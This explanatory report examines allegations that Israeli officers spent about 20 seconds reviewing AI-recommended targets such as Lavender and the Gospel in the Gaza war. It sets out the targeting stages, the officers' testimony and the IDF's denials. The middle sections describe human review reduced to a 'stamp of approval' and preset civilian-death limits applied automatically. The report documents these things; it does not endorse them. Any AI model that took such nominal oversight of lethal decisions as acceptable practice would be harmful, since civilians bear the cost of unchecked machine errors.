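# Reported Seconds-Long Human Approval of AI-Generated Targets in the Gaza War

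## What are target-recommendation systems, and where do humans approve a target?

Target-recommendation systems are computer programs that search intelligence data and suggest people, buildings or equipment for an armed force to attack. Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), used several of them in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. A dispute about how carefully people checked the suggestions began in April 2024, when the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, published accounts by six intelligence officers of a program that they said marks people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a bombing. The IDF replied, in a statement quoted by the academic news site The Conversation, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. How much a short check matters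 depends on what other steps come between a recommendation and a bombing, and on who can stop the process.

The war started on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, broke through Israel's border barrier, massacred civilians and took hostages, as the Warsaw research centre OSW recounts in *Attack and revenge* (2023). The Israeli government says roughly 1,200 people were killed. Israel began retaliating the same day and dropped 6,000 bombs weighing about 4,000 tons in the first five days, according to IDF figures in +972 Magazine's investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023). By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, Brumfiel reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas government, had by then counted more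 than 18,000 dead, most of them women and children.

### Recommending a target and attacking it

The Israeli programs are decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations while a person formally decides. According to Noah Sylvia's *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), such software can clean raw sensor data, search the data for usable intelligence, fill in the details of a target and help plan the strike. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. One example is a munition that circles until its sensor picks up an enemy radar and then dives on the radar. A program that puts an address on an analyst's screen is decision support, however sophisticated it is, because a person must still act before the address is attacked.

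The formal distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons depends on who has the authority to decide, however little that person reviews each recommendation. If an analyst accepts every recommendation unread, the result is the same as if the software had decided. Two law scholars, Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, raised this problem in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024). They wrote that most legal attention had gone to autonomous weapons while decision support spread through armed forces in more ordinary ways. They accepted that these systems keep a human in the loop, but questioned what the supervision is worth when a commander only partly understands the statistical correlations behind a recommendation.

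Many militaries respond with a human-judgment requirement, a rule that a person must exercise real judgment over the use of force. One wording is "meaningful human control", which Sylvia interprets as requiring people who understand how the system works, can control what it does and are accountable for the outcome.

In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a July 2024 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Sylvia explains that a model would attach a likelihood to each identification instead of a plain yes or no. Someone then has to choose how high the likelihood must be before the military acts on it, and that choice affects thousands of cases before an analyst reviews any of them. A high threshold reduces the number of civilians killed through mistaken identity, if the system is a good one, while a low threshold could make a campaign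 effectively indiscriminate.

The IDF has separate tools for places and for people. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as generating lists of buildings and other structures to attack. It says Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups, and a third tool, Where's Daddy?, is meant to determine when a target is in a particular location.

### From data to a strike

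Three rules of war apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance by choosing a suitable weapon and time or by giving a warning.

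Armies organise targeting differently, but the outline is similar. For example, a militant commander may be living in a particular house. Cameras, radar and intercepted phones produce far more data about the neighbourhood than people could sort by hand, so software usually sorts it first and picks out people, vehicles or signals of interest. People then make a series of decisions about the house, and a refusal at any point can stop the attack.

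1. Target identification: an analyst decides whether the house is a military target at all. If a model suggested it, the analyst should look for support from another kind of source, such as phone signals or an informant, unless the model is close to certain. The analyst can say no by discarding the suggestion.
2. Vetting: somebody other than the analyst examines the file before the house enters the target bank, the store of targets that the air force can draw on later. The reviewer can reject the file or send it back for more evidence.
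3. Collateral damage estimate: planners choose a weapon, an aircraft and a time, and estimate how many civilians the strike would harm. They can drop the plan as too costly, or change it by using a smaller bomb or waiting until the family is out.
4. Legal advice: a military lawyer, in Israel an officer of the Military Advocate General's Corps, considers whether the planned attack would comply with the law, and can object.
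5. Strike approval: a commander decides whether to attack the house at a given time with a given weapon. The commander can refuse or postpone. If the estimate exceeds what the commander may authorise, the decision passes to a superior, who can also refuse.
6. Final check before release: operators look again, often through a drone's camera, to see whether the target is present and who else is there. They or the aircrew can call the strike off.

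Officers and journalists use the word "approve" both for accepting a house as a military target and for ordering it bombed on a particular night. The difference matters when a check lasts only a few seconds, because an analyst who does it during target identification may be one of several people to examine the file, whereas an officer who does it just before the bombing may be the last.

Later decisions do not necessarily correct a mistake made at the start. The lawyer and the commander work mostly from the file, so if it wrongly describes a man as a militant, even a careful collateral damage estimate will count him as the target and only his family as civilians. A former senior Israeli officer told The Washington Post that intelligence reports often did not make clear to commanders whether information came from a human source or from AI. "Everything was treated as the same," another former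 official said, according to the summary in Ynetnews' *'Man replaced by machine'*.

Three people familiar with the work told the Post that before the war, analysts at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence branch, had to support a finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. They said a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it could enter the bank.

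It is harder to establish how closely lawyers examined individual strikes once the war began. Sylvia first wrote, in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even on a day with hundreds of them. In the July 2024 commentary, Sylvia thought it unlikely, given the number of air strikes, that a lawyer had rigorously examined each one, and suggested that legal advice might have shrunk to confirming that the predicted deaths fell within an accepted rate. Neither commentary is based on access to Israeli files. Both descriptions could be accurate, because lawyers could have signed off on every target with very little scrutiny of each.

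A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths can have a similar effect on strike approval, because a commander has less to weigh when a case falls under the limit. One source told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack every target on file if the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer. An official who had worked on earlier campaigns recalled that strikes on a house with the same estimate were not always approved, and that a senior Hamas commander had to be living there. The United States used a comparable limit in Iraq and Afghanistan.

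The final check varies just as widely. A source told +972 Magazine that when the IDF planned to bring down a high-rise in earlier campaigns, it telephoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched by drone as people left, which took two to three hours. The magazine found at least two residential towers that collapsed under bombing without warning after 7 October. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, confirmed on the record that the IDF no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy".

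All of these stages belong to a planned attack. A dynamic strike is aimed at a target that has just appeared and may soon vanish, so the same decisions must be made within minutes, often under looser rules of engagement. Zitun described such a case in *New Target Detection Capabilities Ease Advance of IDF Ground Forces*, published by the Israeli news site Ynet in autumn 2023. A sensor detected a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile. Within six minutes, other intelligence assets had locked on to the squad and a nearby jet had been assigned the mission. Few people would want a two-source rule and a long legal review in that situation. A family home that an analyst has marked as a militant's residence is different because the building will still be there the next day, although the militant may have left.

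### Why the IDF wanted targets faster

The IDF had a practical reason to automate part of this work, because it had run out of targets in earlier campaigns. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had no targets of military value left after about ten days of fighting in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. On the eleventh day of the 2021 campaign, Military Intelligence officers announced that they had almost used up their target bank for Gaza and were using AI to help create new targets during the fighting, according to Zitun's *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit*.

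The magazine's figures for successive campaigns show how far the pace later rose. The daily averages follow by division.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, from 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
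| Current war, to 10 November 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

To address the shortage, Israel announced a targeting directorate in 2019, staffed with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to fill the target bank before a war began. Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until early 2023, described it in an interview for Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* as a machine that turns vast amounts of data into targets. He said the IDF had once produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but the directorate produced 100 a day in 2021, and the military attacked half of them.

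The claims all describe faster target production, but the size of the gain varies widely. Seven months earlier Kochavi had told a conference that AI now produced as many targets in a month as had once taken a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*. That is a twelvefold increase, while going from 50 a year to 100 a day would be more than seven-hundredfold. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. The figures may count different things, such as finished targets versus suggestions.

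*The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", argues for a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets during a war. Abraham identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, and Ynetnews later named him as Yossi Sariel. He argues that the machine would relieve a "human bottleneck", which, in the passage Abraham quotes, includes both locating new targets and deciding to approve them.

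The passage is relevant to later events because it includes approval, though it does not prove that anyone planned to eliminate review. A better-prepared file also shortens a decision. Sharma's summary in the *Journal of Defence Studies* describes the book's idea of a "target in context" that exists before the battle begins, and its aim of connecting an "intelligence factory", which creates targets, with a "fire factory", which engages them at the right time with a suitable weapon. The book was one officer's vision and not IDF doctrine. But that officer ran the unit that built the tools, and according to the Post's investigation, he and other senior intelligence officials believed that machine learning could greatly speed up making and validating targets.

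### The Gospel and Fire Factory

Unit 8200 developed the Gospel, which won an internal innovation award in 2020. According to Mimran, other programs first collect and classify intelligence, and the Gospel then turns the results into a recommendation for a human analyst. According to press reports, it generated about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in its 2021 campaign. Afterward, a senior Intelligence Corps officer called AI "a key component and power multiplier", in a remark that The EurAsian Times quoted from The Jerusalem Post.

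The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, found a flaw in the Gospel's training in an early review of the 2021 campaign. It reported that the system had plenty of data on what counted as a target but lacked data on what analysts had decided was not one, because the IDF had not kept the candidates they rejected. A model trained mostly on accepted targets has few examples of what experienced analysts would reject, so it is likely to recommend too many targets. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the IDF had since corrected this, but no one has published evidence showing whether it has.

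On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the IDF published a post describing the Gospel as a set of automatic tools for producing targets "at a fast pace". An unnamed official promised great damage to the enemy with minimal harm to people not involved. The software recommends targets, and a human analyst decides whether to pass them on to forces in the field. Targets can go to the air force, the navy or, through an app called Pillar of Fire, directly to ground commanders.

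The IDF also said that it aims for a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's. RUSI's commentary observes that the military did not explain what happens when the two differ. It is also unclear whether analysts reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. If they do, a match is a real second opinion, but otherwise it may show only that they found no reason to object.

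Four weeks later, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published their investigation, based on conversations with seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. A former intelligence officer said that the Gospel made possible a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality. The officer added that a person would go over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". A source who had worked in the targeting directorate said that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had no time to look into any of them deeply, and felt judged by how many they produced.

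The IDF answered the magazine's enquiry in general terms, saying that it follows international law and attacks military targets, and that Hamas hides among civilians. The two sides agreed that a machine recommends a target and a person then confirms it, but disagreed about how much the confirmation involved. The testimony on that point is limited, since some of the sources had served only in earlier campaigns and none gave a figure for how long a check took.

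The most quoted number from this period, 15,000 targets in 35 days, comes from an IDF *Operational Update* of November 2023. It counts everything the military struck and doesn't show how many of those targets began as recommendations from the Gospel. The targeting directorate had entered the war with several thousand identified targets in Gaza, by Zitun's account, and many of these would have gone through the slower pre-war vetting. As those targets ran low, the IDF turned to the Gospel to generate hundreds of new ones quickly, according to the Post's investigation. The share of targets produced in a hurry probably grew over those weeks, but nobody outside the IDF can say by how much.

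Some analysts doubted at first that the Gospel did as much as the IDF or its critics suggested. Sylvia argued in the first RUSI commentary that the Gospel would be far more advanced than any other military system in use if it could weigh many kinds of intelligence and turn them into a finished target. Sylvia thought it more likely that software flagged patterns and people created the targets. By July 2024 Sylvia conceded that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many such assumptions, but still called the facts contentious without access to the systems.

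Fire Factory, the other program that the IDF discussed before the war, is used after targets have been identified. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), it uses data about targets the military has already approved to calculate munition loads, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones in order of priority, and propose a schedule. It was first used in combat in 2021. An IDF official told Bloomberg that human operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans.

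Because software speeds up both the search for targets and the planning of raids, human review takes up a larger share of the time that remains. In a July 2023 interview quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Colonel Uri, an officer in the IDF's information technology division, said that work that used to take hours now took minutes, with "a few more minutes for human review". He added that for the more complex AI components, he was sometimes satisfied with traceability instead of explainability. He wanted to be able to follow and monitor the critical parts of the process, even if he didn't understand everything the software did.

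## What did the April 2024 reports say about how officers checked targets?

The 20-second figure comes from one senior intelligence officer, whom Abraham calls B. He said he spent about that long on each person Lavender had marked, to confirm that the person was male. Other officers supported parts of his account, but none gave a time. The check applied to suspected junior militants in the early part of the war, and an estimate of civilian deaths was still supposed to follow before the air force bombed.

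### The six officers and the three outlets

Abraham wrote that all six officers had served in the army during the war and had worked first-hand with AI that generated targets for assassination. He did not name them, but he identified five by the letters A. to E. and sometimes gave a detail about their work. A. and B. served in target operation rooms, and C. used several of the automated programs. He attributed many other remarks only to "one source" or "another source". These sources may include the sixth officer as well as A. to E., so readers cannot tell from the number of quotations how many officers are speaking.

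The support that Abraham reports varies from claim to claim.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The check took "20 seconds", or "a few seconds" | B. alone |
| Officers had to check only that a junior target was male | An unstated number of sources, including B. |
| A sample check found Lavender 90% accurate | An unstated number of sources |
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four sources |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two sources |
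| The army used only unguided bombs on junior targets | Three sources |
| The army bombed a home while the intended target was elsewhere | Three sources, who said they had witnessed such a case |

The same accounts also appeared in Local Call and the Guardian, but the Guardian's report is not a separate confirmation. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, a newsletter for the business magazine Fortune, wrote that +972 had shared the accounts with the Guardian. In the Guardian's version, as Ynetnews summarised it, an officer said that everyone had lost people on 7 October and that the machine's detachment made the work easier. B. says the same in Abraham's article.

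Nobody outside the three newsrooms had checked the claims when the first responses appeared. Meyer wrote that Fortune could not verify the accounts. The White House spokesman John Kirby told CNN that the United States had not verified them either, according to a Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Meyer also attributed the seconds-long check to "the intelligence officers", though it came from one man's description of his own routine.

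The Washington Times (2024) called Abraham "not a dispassionate observer" and noted that he had written in November 2023 about Israel's bombing of a close friend's home. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said openly that his investigations set out to expose war crimes, and that he sometimes talks to a source for four to six hours and leaves most of it out of the story. His purpose could easily have influenced which remarks he chose. But that purpose is a weaker explanation for the 20-second figure, because B. partly defended the system. He told Abraham that Lavender "has proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. objected instead to the scale of the killing, which he thought would help Hamas recruit in ten years' time.

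Abraham said in the podcast that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three people, and often four or five, to confirm a point. That rule adds little support for the 20-second figure, since other officers could hardly confirm how long B. spent on each target. It adds more support for the claim that officers checked only whether the target was male, if Abraham applied the rule there.

Israeli law requires the magazine to submit articles with new information on security matters to the military censor, who can demand deletions, and forbids it to reveal what the censor removed. The published reports may therefore lack details that would have helped readers judge the claims. Clearance by the censor does not mean that the IDF accepted those claims.

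Besides the interviews, Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel described a system that learns the features of known militants, ranks other people by their similarity to them and applies a threshold. He said that the military had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions in the end. The lecture supports the claim that the IDF had software for rating people, but it took place before the war, so it is not evidence of how long officers spent checking a target in October 2023.

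### Twenty seconds for each target

"I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. told Abraham, and said he did dozens every day. He also said that a human had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". At 20 seconds each, fifty targets would take less than 17 minutes, so the checks probably filled only a small part of B.'s working day.

B. checked the person's sex. The army assumed that the military wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake by Lavender. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that he listened to intercepted calls, although Abraham does not describe the material. If the person was a man, B. said, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

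That condition places B.'s check within target identification, before the decision to bomb a particular house. Abraham's introduction is less exact. It says the officer spent the 20 seconds "before authorizing a bombing", which sounds like a final check before the strike. The distinction is less reassuring than it could be because, according to the sources, nobody examined the man's identity again later. They said the check for sex was the only human supervision required before bombing a suspected junior militant's home.

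The sources said that officers had no duty to ask why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence behind the choice. If the system classed a man as a militant, they said, the army essentially asked officers to treat that as an order. The IDF denies this and says that an analyst must examine each target independently. Having no duty to look is different from being forbidden to, and none of the six sources describes an officer getting into trouble for opening a file. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

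B. said that he and other officers at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but stopped when they found that it was right most of the time.

Speaking of the thousands of people the army had killed, B. also said that officers "didn't go through them one by one" and put everything into automated systems. This is harder to reconcile with a check on every target. He may have meant that nobody reviewed the evidence on each man, in which case officers could still have spent 20 seconds checking the target's voice. Or some names may have gone through without even that check.

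### From a sample to a list of 37,000

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for a senior militant it could kill at home even if civilians were there. Before the army authorised such a killing, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. Staff called this process "incrimination". There were only a few dozen such targets, so people could work through each case.

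The sources said that after 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and, as B. put it, "didn't know who the junior operatives were". One source who worked on the new targets called them "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill an ordinary foot soldier.

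Lavender, which rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, supplied the missing names. Officers at first treated it as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, around 21 October, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

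This manual check was the most thorough human review that the sources described after Lavender came into use. It was meant to determine whether the army could rely on the system, and it replaced individual review for everyone outside the sample. Abraham does not report what evidence the staff used to decide whether Lavender was right, or how high a rating a person needed to enter the sample. The missing rating matters because the rating required for a strike changed. On days when too few people qualified, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

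B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 names and that its length depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined the term broadly, Lavender began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. Another source said that it also marked some minors, because targets did not have to be over 17. At B.'s pace, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The older incrimination process could not have covered a list that long in the first weeks of a war.

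The 37,000 were people whom Lavender had marked as suspected militants, and most of them cannot have died in strikes aimed at them. C. said that if an attack fell through, officers moved on to the next target, since "you have another 36,000 waiting". The death toll also supports this conclusion. Abraham cites Gaza's health ministry for about 15,000 Palestinians killed in the first six weeks and describes this as almost half of the toll by April 2024. That implies somewhat more than 30,000 deaths from every kind of attack, including many women and children whom nobody had marked. B. spoke of "thousands" killed, but no source said how many strikes began with a name from Lavender.

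### From the list to the bombing

The air force needed a location to strike for each person on the list. The sources said that the army's surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a family house, and that several automatic programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", detected when a marked person entered that house. These programs tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing.

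Officers entered names into the tracking programs, and the sources mention no formal check on that step. The sources said officers entered several thousand people in the first two weeks, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source later added about 1,200 targets in one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. He may have affected more people that day than B. did in several weeks of 20-second checks. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that senior levels did not make such decisions.

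All six sources agreed to some extent with the IDF's argument that Hamas operates among civilians, for example by running tunnels under hospitals and schools. But several said the army routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place. A. said that officers bombed homes "as a first option" because it was easier. As further evidence, Abraham cites United Nations figures for the first month of the war, in which 6,120 of the dead, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. These figures are consistent with a policy of bombing people at home, but they do not show which of those homes officers had found through Lavender.

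The army's choice of weapon put more people at risk. It wanted to save its guided bombs, so it hit junior targets with unguided ones that could bring a small building down on everybody inside. One source said the army would leave a junior militant alone if he lived in a high-rise, because killing him there would have taken a more precise and expensive bomb. For the other houses, C. said, the only question was whether the collateral damage was acceptable.

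The army used a preset limit on how many civilians it could kill in a strike on a junior militant. In the past, the sources said, it had authorised no civilian deaths when it assassinated low-ranking militants. One source put the limit in the first weeks of the war at 20 civilians for each junior target, and another put it at 15. Both may be right, because the limit changed. B. recalled a limit of 15 in the first week, although he also said that officers at that time "didn't really count people" in the houses they bombed. The limit then fell to five, which made attacks difficult because a man's whole family was often at home, and later rose again. A. remembered a limit of 20 for most of the time A. worked in the operation room, and said that officers needed no special permission to go that high. According to the sources, nobody weighed the value of killing a particular junior militant against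 the deaths expected from bombing the house.

To apply the limit, officers needed to know how many people were inside. In previous wars intelligence staff spent a long time finding out, but in this one, the sources said, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, it counted a house with ten residents as holding five people. Under a limit of five, officers could attack the house even if all ten had stayed. The army did not watch the houses to check these estimates, and one source recalled an attack on a house where several families were hiding together without the officers knowing. For junior targets, the "examination of collateral damage" that B. mentioned as a further condition was therefore mostly another automatic calculation.

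Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., and officers then learned that he had already moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. A source said officers sometimes double-checked a target's location, and at other times it was enough for them that he had been in the house within the last few hours.

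After strikes on senior militants, Israeli intelligence checked whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. Officers received a report on whether the building had blown up but did not know whether the target was among the dead.

### Senior commanders

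None of the sources described a seconds-long check for senior commanders. One officer, who defended relying on Lavender, said it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify the information on a senior commander. For a junior militant, he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error, including the risk of attacking the wrong person.

The army took this greater care over identity but also set a much higher limit on civilian deaths. On several occasions, the sources said, it authorised killing more than 100 civilians to reach one battalion or brigade commander. B. recalled that officers knew they would kill more than 100 civilians when they struck the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion on 2 December 2023. Another source said that the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths in the attack on Ayman Nofal, who commanded the Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October. It knew only roughly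 where he was and destroyed several buildings in the Al-Bureij refugee camp. These figures are the deaths the army was prepared to accept, not counts of the dead. A paramedic at Al-Bureij counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and residents kept digging for five days. D. said that the army calculated in advance how many civilians it would kill for a commander of each rank.

For comparison, Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Gersten said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. When the target was a low-level commander, his limit on civilian deaths was typically zero. A longer identity check can protect people the army might mistake for the target, but it doesn't protect his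 neighbours if the army permits hundreds of civilian deaths in the strike.

### How long the practice lasted

The sources disagreed about the dates. E. said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only during the first week or two of the war, and that it stopped mainly to save bombs in case of war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But officers received approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If both dates are right, the approval came just as the large-scale bombing was ending, and the male-only check preceded relatively few strikes.

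Another source, who remembered a longer campaign, said that officers put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking programs a few weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. Abraham later said on +972 Magazine's podcast that, apart from the limit on civilian deaths, checking the target's sex was the only supervision for many months, whereas his article refers to the first weeks and the early stages of the war.

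By April 2024, the sources said, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. Most homes in Gaza were also damaged or destroyed, and almost the whole population had fled, so programs that detected when people returned to their own address had become less useful.

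## What does the Israeli military say about how targets are approved?

The IDF says a trained analyst identifies every target, a second intelligence officer approves the finding, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. An officer who accepted a name from Lavender after checking only that the person was male would be violating those rules. The IDF has given this account in growing detail since 2024, and it denies that AI has ever chosen a target by itself. It has not said how long an analyst spends on each target.

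### The statements of April and June 2024

In a written reply to the officers' claims, published in full in April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that what the newspaper called a system was a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence on the military operatives of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. According to the IDF, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in IDF directives.

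The IDF did not explain how people are added to the database or whether the database assigns anyone a rating. If it holds information on operatives but does not list confirmed ones, analysts must still establish whether some of the people in it are militants. In *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI*, Davies and McKernan compare the denial with a 2023 lecture in which Colonel Yoav described using machine learning for "finding new terrorists". The IDF wrote its denial in the present tense, which leaves open what it used in 2021 or in October 2023.

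Much of the IDF's reply concerned the bombing itself. It said that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, using what they know before the strike. It said that unguided bombs are standard weapons that trained pilots can drop precisely using the aircraft's systems, and that most of its munitions were guided. It did not deny using unguided bombs on junior militants. It also said that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. The policy could have stayed the same even if the officers are right, because they described a change in which lawful targets the army chose to bomb at home.

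The IDF ended its statement by rejecting the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It did not address the narrower practice the officers had described, which was bombing men marked as targets when they were at home.

The IDF (2024) published *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. According to the paper, the rules for identifying and approving targets come mainly from a standard operating procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, which binds all intelligence officers and is part of their training. A trained and authorised analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it. Technology may not make this determination in a person's place. The intelligence officers who identify a target do not decide whether to strike it.

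The second approval is the most direct official answer to the 20-second claim. If another officer reviewed each name after B. did, his short check would have been only the first identity check. The six officers described no such review for junior militants.

The IDF also said that the Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to examine more closely. In November 2023, it had presented the program as a way to produce targets quickly. The two descriptions are compatible, since a suggestion can become a target once an analyst confirms it, but the later one gives the analyst a much larger role. According to the IDF, the analyst must explore a suggestion thoroughly and examine the sources behind it, adding other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". This sounds looser than the reported pre-war rule of at least two independent sources,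 although a suggestion from the Gospel may already rest on several sources.

The IDF's instructions for Lavender are less detailed. The IDF calls it a general-purpose database, says that it regularly updates and verifies the data, and says that nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he is in it. It does not specify what else an analyst must find. B.'s check, listening to a man's voice, could satisfy that rule if read literally, but it would still fail the requirement in the April statement, because hearing that someone is male does not verify that he belongs to an armed group.

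The IDF wrote about the regulations "in force" and said it updates the procedure when necessary. It did not say whether the version it described in June 2024 also applied in October 2023.

### The replies to The New York Times

On 26 December 2024 The New York Times published an investigation into how the IDF conducted air strikes in the first weeks of the war. The IDF's first reply, which said little about technology, stressed the scale of the Hamas attack and said that IDF directives always instruct commanders to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also said that IDF directives had mandated all of the actions in that period and that its forces had carried them out accordingly.

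A month later the IDF (2025) gave a longer and more cautious answer. Three officers had told the Times that some units considered anyone listed on Lavender a confirmed militant. The IDF said it was "currently unaware of such occurrences", which would breach its protocols. It suggested that the officers might not have known all the facts or realized that a commander could later have stopped such an attack. The IDF said it could not examine their knowledge or credibility because the newspaper had not named them.

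The IDF pointed out that these were three officers among more than a hundred interviewees, and that the Times had not presented the practice as a general trend. The small number is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the hundred may never have worked with Lavender. But the IDF's caution is reasonable. A headquarters can know its rules without knowing what every unit did in the first weeks of a war, and "currently unaware" is more believable than a flat denial.

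The IDF says the reported limits on civilian deaths determine who may approve a strike, whereas the Times had given the impression that officers had sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each air strike. According to the IDF, if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the decision goes to a higher command level, and the thresholds may be adjusted as circumstances change. Even when the estimate is below the threshold, the commander must assess whether that particular strike would be proportionate.

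This explanation fits some of the 2024 testimony. A. recalled that officers needed no special permission to strike when they expected up to 20 civilian deaths, which is what a threshold of 20 would mean in practice. But the officers said that nobody weighed each case below that threshold, while the IDF says that its regulations always require commanders to do so.

The IDF responded more firmly to the higher figures, saying that it had never authorised an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people if the attack "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". It added that it had attacked senior figures who were operating with lower-ranking militants from essential military infrastructure, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. Its denial, limited to attacks aimed only at a single commander, may therefore not cover some of the strikes the officers described.

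The Times also wrote that officers "often lacked the time or resources" to use certain methods of estimating civilian harm. The IDF accepted that this was true in some phases of the war, saying the methods were not feasible then, but denied breaking the law. This is its clearest acknowledgement that it dropped a safeguard under pressure. The admission concerns estimates of how many civilians were in danger, and the IDF has made no similar admission about checks on a target's identity. It described its use of a neighbourhood's evacuation rate to estimate how many people remained as "occasional", and said its methods had high accuracy rates but gave no figures.

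### Targets that officers rejected

In May 2025, during the IDF's Operation Gideon's Chariots offensive, unnamed defence sources told Ynetnews that hundreds of potential targets had failed during approval. One official said that every officer in the process could halt a strike or object to it. If the figure is right, approval was more than a formality in that period.

The sources did not say how many targets had entered the process, so the rejection rate cannot be calculated from "hundreds". Rejecting 300 of 600 targets would be strict, but 300 of 30,000 would be only 1%. The sources also said that the rejections were over proportionality or the possible presence of hostages. They did not mention any target being rejected because a reviewer found that he was not a militant, which is the mistake a longer identity check would be meant to catch. The claim also concerns an offensive a year and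 a half after the weeks that B. described.

### The film NAZA and the seven stages

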